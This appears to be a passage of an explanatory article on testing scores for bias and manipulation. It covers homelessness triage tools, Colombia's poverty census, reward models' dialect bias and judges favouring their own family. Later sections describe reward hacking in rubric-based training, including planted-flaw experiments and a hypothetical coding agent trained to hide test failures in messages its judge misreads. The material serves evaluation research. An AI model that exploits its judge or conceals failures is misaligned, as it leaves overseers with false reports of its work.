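log odds of a yes = a + b × rest score + c × group + d × rest score × group

The rest score is the total on the other items, and group is 1 for Group A and 0 for Group B. If d is zero, the odds ratio between the groups is eᶜ at every rest score; otherwise, it changes with the rest score. For example, the two groups might answer alike when they have few other problems and differently when they have many.

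Matching people by how many other problems they have can change the odds ratio between groups. Suppose that in both groups, 20 percent of people with few other problems say yes, and so do 60 percent of people with many. If half of Group A and a quarter of Group B have many other problems, then 40 percent of Group A and 30 percent of Group B say yes overall. The odds ratio is 1.56 without matching, but 1 among people with the same level of other problems.

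Matching on the rest of the test also misses any bias that all the items share equally. If every item understates Group B's problems to the same extent, the rest score is too low as well, and the matched comparison shows no difference. Differences on several items can cancel out in the total, so one biased item doesn't prove that the total is biased.

### What C4 Innovations found

Wilkey and colleagues, working for C4 Innovations, analyzed combined data on 18,793 single adults who took the VI-SPDAT in Portland, Seattle or Roanoke between 2014 and 2018. White people averaged 9.16 points and people of color 8.71. The gap is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, but it affected recommendations, since 63.4 percent of White people scored 8 or more, compared with 57.9 percent of people of color.

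C4's report wrongly describes people of color as 32 percent less likely to get a high score. The odds ratio was 0.76, so their odds were 24 percent lower. The inverse of that ratio is 1.32, which means that White people's odds were 32 percent higher. Measured by probability instead of odds, people of color were 5.5 percentage points, or about 9 percent, less likely to score 8 or more.

Combining everyone who isn't White also hides large differences.

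| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 949 | 10.83 |
| White | 9,815 | 9.16 |
| More than one race | 833 | 9.01 |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 392 | 8.66 |
| African American | 6,431 | 8.39 |
| Asian | 373 | 8.07 |

Race also predicted who got the point on 11 of the 16 parts of the tool. White people were more likely to get it on eight, with the widest gaps on substance use and mental health. People of color were more likely to get it on three: sleeping outdoors, having no meaningful daily activities and having trouble with self-care.

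All of these results concern averages, for the total or for one part at a time. Wilkey and colleagues did not match people on their other answers, so the results don't show differential item functioning. Fewer people of color may have had drug problems, or fewer may have been willing to report them to an interviewer. The researchers argue that the tool favors White people for housing because eight parts lean toward them and three lean the other way. It did favor them in that more of them reached the cut-off, but the count can't show whether they needed housing more.

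They also point out that some answers predicted a high total more strongly for White people. Sleeping outdoors, for instance, multiplied the odds of scoring 8 or more by 4.3 for White people and by 2.9 for people of color. But that answer adds one point to anyone's total, so the difference probably reflects which other problems tend to accompany sleeping outdoors in each group.

For families, the study found no reliable link between race and the type of housing the tool recommended. The researchers suggest that communities examine why, since many of them used the single-adult questions for families too.

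### Questions about trauma

In *Invisible intersectionality in measuring vulnerability among individuals experiencing homelessness*, Cronley (2022) compared VI-SPDAT scores across combinations of race and gender. Cronley expected Black women to have the highest scores, because women without shelter face a high risk of trauma and Black people are more likely to become homeless. Cheng and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that the tool is racially biased.

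The expected difference between groups determines what a fair result would look like. In C4's data, people of color were about as likely as White people to get the point for abuse or trauma (odds ratio 0.90, interval 0.75 to 1.08). If Black women had experienced more trauma, equal reporting would mean the question missed more of theirs. This is plausible given the research Wilkey and colleagues cite on the barriers that keep Black women from disclosing sexual assault.

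A higher rate of homelessness among Black people doesn't mean that homeless Black women have experienced more trauma than homeless White women. Testing whether they have would take an independent measure of trauma, such as an interview with a clinician whom the women know and trust. Researchers could then compare how Black and White women with similar histories answered the VI-SPDAT question.

### The Utah item analysis

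The Utah project tested for differential item functioning, using logistic and ordinal regression on all four forms of the tool. Rehn reports that people of color, men, older adults and veterans received lower vulnerability scores than White people, women, younger adults and non-veterans. People of color also had one of the highest rates of return to shelter when they did not get housing.

The return rates matter because the item analysis alone can't show that a total is too low. If risk rose with the score in the same way for everyone, a group with lower scores should return less often. A group that scores lower and returns more often probably has more risk than its scores indicate. Comparing the groups' return rates at each score would test differential prediction more directly.

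A high return rate can also have causes that the questions don't cover. Two people with identical health problems have different chances of leaving a shelter if one has a brother with a spare room and landlords discriminate against the other. The VI-SPDAT could measure both people's health correctly and still rank them wrongly for housing, and rewriting the health questions wouldn't fix that. With tens of thousands of records, even trivial differences between groups on an item can be statistically significant, so a community would want to know how many points each difference changes the score by before deciding what to rewrite.

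The Housing Prioritization Tool, the successor that Fackler and colleagues studied, did better on race. They tested it for scalar invariance, which means that people at the same level of an underlying factor have the same expected answers whatever their group. The tool passed fully for race but not for gender, so a man and a woman with the same total may differ in vulnerability, and comparing their scores is risky. Because the tool also failed the test of convergent validity, it is unclear what the factors measure, even for race.

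### Racial gaps in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles researchers approached the problem from the outcome. They took people who went on to have an adverse event and calculated how much risk each tool had predicted for them. If these people had an average predicted risk of 46 percent, the tool had missed 54 percent. The USC Center for AI in Society calls this the generalized false negative rate:

generalized false negative rate = 1 − average predicted risk among people who had an event

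The VI-SPDAT's error rate was 54 percent for White people. It was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people. The revised tool reduced these gaps to 0.7 and 0.2 points. Some error was unavoidable, since even the researchers' most detailed model, which used county records, had an error rate of 42 percent.

This measure compares people with the same outcome instead of the same score, and the two approaches can give different results. Suppose a tool assigns everyone a risk of either 20 or 60 percent, and both figures are exactly right for both groups. The groups differ only in how many people have the 60 percent risk.

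| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 25 |
| People with a 20% risk | 50 | 75 |
| Events among high-risk people | 30 | 15 |
| Events among low-risk people | 10 | 15 |
| Generalized false negative rate | 50% | 60% |

The same score predicts the same risk in both groups, yet the rate is 10 points higher for Group B, so a gap of 5.9 points doesn't by itself prove differential prediction. But the researchers also write that Black and Latino clients generally got lower VI-SPDAT scores even when they were more likely to have an adverse event. That can't happen if each score means the same risk for everyone and risk rises with the score.

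The result also depends on which events researchers count. If they include jail bookings, heavier policing of Black neighborhoods would raise Black clients' recorded risk and could make the VI-SPDAT look more biased than it is. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison with only deaths or hospital stays.

### Fairer scores, but no smaller gap in services

Cheng and colleagues examined what happened after Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with a tool based on county records. They studied 6,542 assessments of Black and White single adults between January 2018 and March 2022. For assessments made before the change, they also calculated the score the new tool would have given.

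| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before the change | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average new score, same period | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Enrolled with a housing provider, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled with a housing provider, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took the backup survey, after | 11.8% | 24.5% |

Before the change, Black and White clients with the same VI-SPDAT score were about equally likely to enroll with a housing provider. White clients enrolled more often overall, at least partly because they had higher scores. The new tool gave the two groups similar scores, which should have narrowed the enrollment gap. Enrollment rose for both groups, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap narrowed.

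Much of the remaining gap came from the backup survey, which county staff use when a client has few local records. White clients were about twice as likely to take it, because the county had less data on them. Among clients who took the survey, 30.0 percent of White clients enrolled, compared with 15.4 percent of Black clients. Rules that favor people with long-term homelessness or certain other characteristics also contributed, but there were too few surveys to separate these causes.

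The county's rule of using the higher of the two scores may add to the problem. Among people who took the survey, the two scores were essentially unrelated. If both were random numbers from 1 to 10, a single score would average 5.5, but the higher of the two would average 7.15. The survey is a sensible remedy when a low score only reflects missing records, but it also gives people a second chance at a high score. A county that tests only its main tool for bias would miss this effect. The pandemic began shortly before the change, so some of the shift in enrollment may be unrelated to either tool.

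### Reward models and African American English

In AI evaluations, a "group" can be the people whose language or views appear in a conversation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and used software to rewrite the prompts and responses in the dialect. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score in the original version, but in the dialect version it gave the higher score to a response that gave the PIN as 1234.

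All 17 reward models chose the better response less often in the dialect version, by 4 percentage points on average. For 12 of them, the drop was too large to attribute to chance. This is close to a test of differential prediction, because it compares how well rewards match human preferences in each dialect. The comparison assumes that people who preferred a response in the original would still prefer it after the rewrite.

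Another test kept the prompt in the dialect and changed only the response. On average, every reward model rewarded the response in mainstream English more than the same response in the dialect, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained with these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English. This is easier to defend than the loss of accuracy, because some users may want it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable.

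The researchers tried to hold quality equal, but it is unclear whether the rewriting software let them do so. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of one of the software's two components 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so the reward models may have penalized awkward writing as well as the dialect.

On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. Most of these pairs came from tweets in the dialect that people had rewritten in mainstream English, whereas in the software test the dialect version was the rewritten one. If reward models generally score original text above rewritten text, that could explain part of both results. The tweets also had no prompts, so they were unlike what a reward model normally grades. To settle the question, speakers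 of the dialect would have to write the prompts and responses themselves.

In a separate study, *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models by changing only the dialect of reasoning problems and keeping the correct answers the same. Eight models' rewards differed reliably by dialect, but the differences were small, and their direction depended on the task. On average, rewards were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and higher for African American English on logic and planning problems.

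This design keeps the answer identical, but it compares rewards across two prompts, and rewards are comparable only within a prompt. If every response to one version gets a higher reward, that may not change which response wins. The differences Yang found are therefore weaker evidence of harm than the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found. This limitation doesn't apply to an LLM judge with a fixed rubric, because a score of 0.8 should mean the same for every prompt.

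### Other languages and real differences in quality

Keeping meaning the same is harder across languages than across dialects. Yang checked the dialect pairs with a model that turns texts into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are, with 1 as the closest possible match. The tweets and their mainstream versions scored 0.92 on average, while the mainstream versions and their translations into six languages averaged between 0.53 and 0.87. The lower scores may mean that the translations lost some meaning, or that the model is worse at languages such as Khmer and Yoruba. Even a high score wouldn't guarantee that two sentences make the same claim, since losing one small word can reverse the meaning.

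People who know both languages would therefore have to check the pairs. Sunkavalli's essay audit included Portuguese and English, but it can't show whether judges favor one language, because the essays, rubrics and human graders all differed between the two.

Whether a judge should take off points for a non-native speaker's grammatical mistakes depends on what the score is meant to measure. Mistakes should lower a score for polished prose, but not a score for honesty if the meaning is clear. To test an honesty judge, an evaluator could ask non-native speakers to write accurate and inaccurate messages, have editors correct only the grammar, and compare the scores before and after the edits.

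Lower scores for a group can also be accurate. Yang found that language models solved about 3 percentage points fewer reasoning problems when the problems were in African American English. A judge that gives those wrong answers lower marks is scoring correctly, but the users still get worse help. A developer should check both the judge and the model's answers, because changing the judge's instructions won't improve the answers.

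### Judges that grade their own family

A "group" can also be the family of models that wrote the responses. A judge model may give its own family higher scores because the style resembles its own, or because both models learned the same standard for a good answer. In Lai and colleagues' study of reward models, Gemini 3 Pro may have come first because it reasoned best or because it was also the judge. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of scientific claims by choosing judges from model families that had not written the edits.

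Adding a judge from the other family helps, but it doesn't hold quality equal. Suppose two judges give these average honesty scores to coding agents from two families:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from Family A | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Judge from Family B | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.02 |

The judges disagree by 0.12 about how much better Agent A is. This comparison removes the effect of strictness, since a strict judge lowers both agents' scores, but it can't show which judge is biased. If Agent A's messages deserve 0.10 more, Judge A is right and Judge B's error accounts for the whole disagreement. If they deserve 0.04 more, each judge favors its own family by 0.06.

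To find the real difference, the developer needs a standard that neither family produced, such as test logs. The developer could use the logs to select 200 messages from each agent that hide failures of similar size and difficulty, then count how many each judge passes. People could also rewrite the messages in one plain style, keeping every claim. If the favoritism disappears, the judge was probably responding to style. If it remains, the judge may have a different standard for what an agent has to disclose.

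### Running the test on a behavior rubric

The coding agent's developer can test each criterion in its honesty rubric for differential item functioning. To compare users with different dialects, the developer can create matched pairs instead of searching for similar people.

Speakers of African American English write 300 requests, and other speakers of the dialect check that a mainstream English version of each asks for the same thing. The judge grades the agent's closing message twice, once with each version of the request, while the message and the test log stay the same. To test for bias against the agent's own language, the developer would instead keep the request fixed and change the dialect of the message. The same design works for users' views. For example, a sycophancy test could give the same false belief to users who mention different political parties.

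Suppose the judge gives these verdicts on one criterion, "Reports that two tests failed":

| | Met, dialect version | Unmet, dialect version |
|---|---|---|
| Met, mainstream version | 200 | 36 |
| Unmet, mainstream version | 16 | 48 |

The 248 pairs with matching verdicts show no preference. In the other 52, the judge marked the criterion as met only in the mainstream version 36 times and only in the dialect version 16 times, so the matched odds ratio is 36/16, or 2.25. A judge with no preference would produce a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time. Random grading errors fall equally in both directions, so they are more likely to hide a bias than to create one.

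The developer should repeat this for every criterion and then for the total. If the ten criteria were independent and each had a 5 percent threshold, a fair judge would fail at least one about 40 percent of the time. Lowering each threshold to 0.5 percent keeps that risk near 5 percent.

Comparing families of models is harder because the developer can't write two versions of a response that differ only in which family produced them. The standard remedy is to compare responses that have similar scores on the other criteria. That works poorly when the criteria measure different things, since an agent that lists its files carefully may still hide its failures. It also fails if the judge favors its own family on every criterion. Matching responses on the facts in the test logs avoids both problems.

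Having few models also limits the test. Suppose five of six models from one family meet a criterion on a fixed task, and only one of six from another family does. If the families didn't differ, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, even before the developer matches the models on anything.

Collecting more responses from each model doesn't solve this. If responses from one model have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, 500 of them carry about as much information about the family as 19 independent ones. They do give precise results for that model. A developer choosing between two agents can therefore test whether the judge scores those two fairly, and should repeat the test when a new version replaces either agent or the judge.

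## Check what happens when people or models work toward the score

The checks so far test a score at one moment. Once the score determines who gets an apartment or which responses a model learns to repeat, people and models may change what they do, and the earlier results may no longer hold.

Suppose the coding agent hides a failure in 40 of 100 closing messages. An LLM judge passes all 60 honest messages and 4 of the 40 dishonest ones, so 64 pass. The developer knows the judge misses 10 percent of dishonest messages, corrects for this, and gets the true honesty rate of 60 percent.

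The developer then trains the agent to write messages that pass. Training rewards deserved and mistaken passes equally, so both kinds of message become more common. After training, 80 messages are honest and 20 hide a failure, but 16 of those 20 use wording that the judge misreads. The judge now passes 96 messages. Correcting this with the old error rate gives (0.96 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 96 percent, while the true rate is 80 percent.

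The judge hasn't changed in this example. Its error rate rose because training made the kinds of messages it misjudges more common in the sample. The agent also became more honest, which makes the problem harder to notice.

When a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the score, AI researchers call it reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

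judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Bias here means anything the judge rewards apart from quality. Reward hacking occurs when training raises average bias while average quality stays level or falls. Housing applicants can also raise the bias part of their score by learning which answers increase the total, or lower it by hiding their problems.

### A poverty score in Colombia

The clearest evidence that people manipulate triage scores comes from outside homeless services. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed families for a national Census of the Poor, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people.

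Local officials learned the formula sometime after July 1997. The distribution of scores then had a sharp break at exactly 47, with many more families just inside the cut-off than just outside it. Camacho and Conover also calculated the score from three national household surveys, in which families had nothing to gain from their answers. Those scores had no break, so changes in the economy can't explain the one in the census.

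The researchers then looked for municipalities where many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent scored below 47, and 91 percent had their interviews after 1997. The 97 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the census covered poorer neighborhoods, where many families would have qualified anyway. The recorded score usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the manipulation must have happened in the answers, where an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed it.

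The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits Camacho and Conover's explanation that politicians used the program to win votes. But no one can tell from the records who changed a particular answer. Camacho and Conover also mention stories of families hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview.

A community could look for a similar break in its VI-SPDAT scores. If the cut-off is 8, and 900 people score 6, 850 score 7 and 1,300 score 8, someone should find out why so many scored 8. This check works only if everyone knows the cut-off and it stays the same. Where apartments are very scarce, the score a person needs depends on how many are free that month, so inflated scores would be spread over the top of the range.

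### Coached answers and hidden problems

The evidence on the VI-SPDAT comes mostly from interviews. In 2019, Brown, Fyall and colleagues interviewed 18 tenants, 27 staff members and 11 policy leaders in King County, which includes Seattle, for *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* (2021). The table separates what people said about themselves from what they said or suspected about others.

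| What people reported | Effect on score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor told a tenant that 16 or 17 gave a good chance of housing, and the tenant answered with that in mind | Higher | Tenant's own account |
| A tenant denied problems in the first interview, having learned not to share such things | Lower | Tenant's own account |
| Some assessors repeated the interview until the client got a priority score | Higher | Reports about other people |
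| Clients exaggerate because of what they hear on the street | Higher | Suspicion |
| Undocumented immigrants hold back for fear of deportation | Lower | Suspicion |

Other tenants knew that a high score would help them but said they had not exaggerated. The study can't show how common any of this is, since it covered only a few people and all the tenants had already found housing through the system.

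Evidence from other places is thinner. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Karusala and colleagues in which workers sometimes reassessed clients to justify a match when the score differed from their view of the client's vulnerability. Minnesota Housing, a state agency, published survey comments in which one provider worried that explaining the scoring to clients would encourage them to give answers that raised their scores, but the provider didn't report a case of this happening.

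Underreporting worries researchers at least as much as exaggeration. Wilkey and colleagues think people are likely to understate their problems and so miss out on housing. They quote a Minnesota assessor who thought some questions seemed incriminating. A King County policy leader described interviewers in a shelter that required sobriety asking people about drug use. In a USC Center for AI in Society survey of 45 Los Angeles providers, more than two thirds called the sensitivity of the questions a serious challenge, and 52 percent said the same about clients' trust.

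Coaching can make a score more accurate by leading people to disclose problems they would otherwise hide, such as an addiction. One Los Angeles provider described helping clients raise their housing scores, in part by talking to them a week or two before the assessment so they could prepare their answers. But a client's score also rises if they invent an addiction, so a higher score alone can't show whether coaching made it more or less accurate.

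Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose two people both have problems worth 9 points. One hides some and scores 6, while the other has a persistent caseworker and scores 11. Their average is 8.5, close to the correct 9, but the person with the caseworker is five points ahead. Brown and colleagues found that King County had nothing in place to give everyone the same chance of reassessment.

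Some communities let staff challenge a score openly. Under Napa County's *Napa VI-SPDAT Score Revision Policy*, a provider submits documents to a committee, which votes on the change. The committee may still favor clients whose caseworkers argue well, but people other than the caseworker see the evidence.

Colombia's household surveys were a good check because the answers had no consequences for the family. A housing agency could run a similar check by offering a random sample of clients a confidential interview with a clinician who has no say in housing. If VI-SPDAT scores rose from year to year while the clinicians' ratings stayed level, people would probably be learning which answers raise the score. The clinicians would need a way to help anyone they found in danger, so the check would be less separate from services than a household survey.

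### One judge for training and three for checking

AI developers can observe the same process in more detail because they can save every response a model writes during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a single LLM judge supplied the training scores.

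The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of better models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but the researchers did not use its grades in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria before training. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92 percent of both.

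Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the new credits are worth 50 points and the whole panel rejects 20 of those points, the rate is 40 percent. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if every panel model rejects it.

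| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate partly reflects ordinary mistakes, because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on an unmet criterion will eventually credit it. The rate could also rise because the model runs out of real improvements while the judge keeps making the same number of random mistakes. But that would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. Two larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise on medical questions under the weak judge.

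Across all four runs, the training judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented and are about the coding agent.

| Kind of wrong credit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion is enough | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the number of failed tests and the cause, and the message gives only the number |
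| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning not to release the code, and the message says some work remains |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | The criterion asks for an admission that the login test failed, and the message talks about login in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria before training should therefore help with any judge, though it wouldn't prevent the other two kinds of mistakes.

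Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculated how probable the model found those responses with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

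The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric in its prompt as with it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score peaked only at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to detect that earlier peak. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric is good, because the gap measures only how fully the model has absorbed the rubric.

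### Better with the rubric, worse without it

A strong judge prevented most of the wrong credits, but the trained model still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric.

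The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Criteria that rewarded answers for including something, such as a mention of a drug or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing what it should contain. The researchers have not shown that the imbalance in weights caused the decline. Testing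 that would take another training run with different weights.

A developer who checked these models only on HealthBench would have missed the problem. The medical model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. That improvement doesn't prove the training went well, because HealthBench is also a rubric, with 76.1 percent of its weight on including things, and it misses much of what the training rubric misses. Checking one rubric with another can reveal a bad judge, but it may not reveal what both leave out.

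The panel is made of models and could share their biases. Its members agreed with medical and science experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't validate their overall preferences. Patients might value a complete answer more than the panel did, or mind its length less. The drop in factual correctness would be harder to excuse, and doctors could check it directly. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

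On science questions, the panel's preference for the original was weaker, and the model trained with the strong judge won 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric. Its overall quality fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65 points for the model trained with the weak judge. A better judge is therefore worth using, even though it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Planting a flaw to see when a model finds it

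In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has, so Wang and colleagues deliberately added one. They trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was a set of specific words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the model's own answer, or a particular format. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

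The model learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of eight runs. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the bonus had clearly made the two scores diverge and the rewarded feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit the bonus for specific words at step 116, for format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have concluded that the self-praise flaw was harmless.

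Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Training then rewards the feature along with the good answers, even before the model learns to use it alone. This pattern is based on only six runs. In the other two runs, the model may have needed more time.

The damage was clear on tests close to the training task. Training on HealthBench raised the model's score there from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted flaw, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise flaw. On Arena-Hard, a more general test with an LLM judge, the model trained on instructions scored higher with the self-praise flaw (10.5) than without it (8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gave higher scores to the habits the flaw rewarded. If so, it would be a poor choice for detecting them.

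### Remedies during and before training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that changes only how the training program adds up the rubric scores. (They are a different team from the one that compared versions of LLM judges.) At each step, the program ignores a random share of the criteria and grades all responses to the same prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

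Suppose two responses are each 4 points ahead, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. Dropout makes the reward noisier for responses that depend on one criterion, so the model should learn tricks more slowly. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't proved that it explains their results.

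They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. In the medical run without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 percent. The table gives Sonnet's scores for that model on two tests it had not trained on.

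| Training method | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late average | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout improved them by 1 to 7 points without lowering the score on the training rubric, but it only slowed the decline. On ResearchQA, training with the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a model scoring 67.5, about 10 points above the best late average with dropout. Stopping early requires a second judge to find the peak, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't check often.

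Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same exploit. Dropping 60 percent did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's responses from each other lowered the late average on HealthBench-Hard to 27.0, from 28.2 with the untouched rubric, perhaps because it put more weight on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

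A developer can also attack the rubric before training. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as naming Paris as the capital of France and then placing it in Asia. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. The method finds only defects that the attacking model produces and the quality judge detects.

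### Tracking the gap during training

The coding agent's developer can watch for these problems with a measure that plays no part in training.

1. Choose the held-out measure before training starts. It should differ from the rubric in kind, so that both don't leave out the same things. Here the developer uses test logs to count how many closing messages admit every failure. A judge from another model family also grades the messages with the rubric. For qualities that no log records, such as tact, people can compare messages without seeing the rubric.

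2. Grade the same messages with every measure at regular intervals, starting before the first training step. The invented results below come from 500 messages at each checkpoint, all from tasks with at least one failed test.

| Training step | Rubric score, training judge | Rubric score, other judge | Messages that admit every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 68% |
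| 400 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 600 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 58% |

3. Look at how the measures move, not at how far apart they start. The initial difference of 0.08 between the judges may only mean that one is stricter. Up to step 200, all three measures improve. From 200 to 400, both judges' scores rise but honesty doesn't, which points to a fault in the rubric. From 400 to 600, the training judge's score rises much more than the other judge's, so the agent is probably exploiting that judge's mistakes as well.

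4. Read a sample of the newly credited criteria at each checkpoint. People can check 50 of them in an afternoon, and the mistakes will usually show whether to rewrite a criterion or replace the judge.

5. Go back to the best checkpoint, here step 200, and fix the rubric or the judge before training further. Measure the chosen version again on new tasks, because the best of several noisy results is usually a little too high. If the developer uses the held-out measure to choose among dozens of versions, the choice itself favors versions that happen to suit that measure, so another measure should stay out of the selection altogether.

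6. Repeat the earlier checks on the trained agent's own messages. People grade a new sample to find the judge's current error rates, and the developer builds new pairs of edited messages from the agent's new style of writing. In the example at the start of this section, grading the 20 dishonest messages by hand would have shown that the judge now misses 80 percent of them, not 10 percent.

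## Compare published AI evaluations against the full list of checks

A developer who has run all these checks on an honesty rubric can publish the results with the scores, so readers know how far to trust the scores. Several research teams have read many published evaluations and counted how many report any similar checks.

### What surveys of published evaluations found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that each introduced a language-model benchmark. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. (This team is different from those that compared judge versions and tested rubric dropout.) Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.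 The table lists the figures from each review that most closely match the checks.

| Practice | Share that did it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of 445 benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |
| Give any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of 445 benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard | 38% of 210 safety benchmarks | Yu and colleagues |
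| Compare the LLM judge with people | 37.4% of 679 papers that used a judge | Yang and colleagues |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% of 445 benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% of 445 benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of 445 benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |

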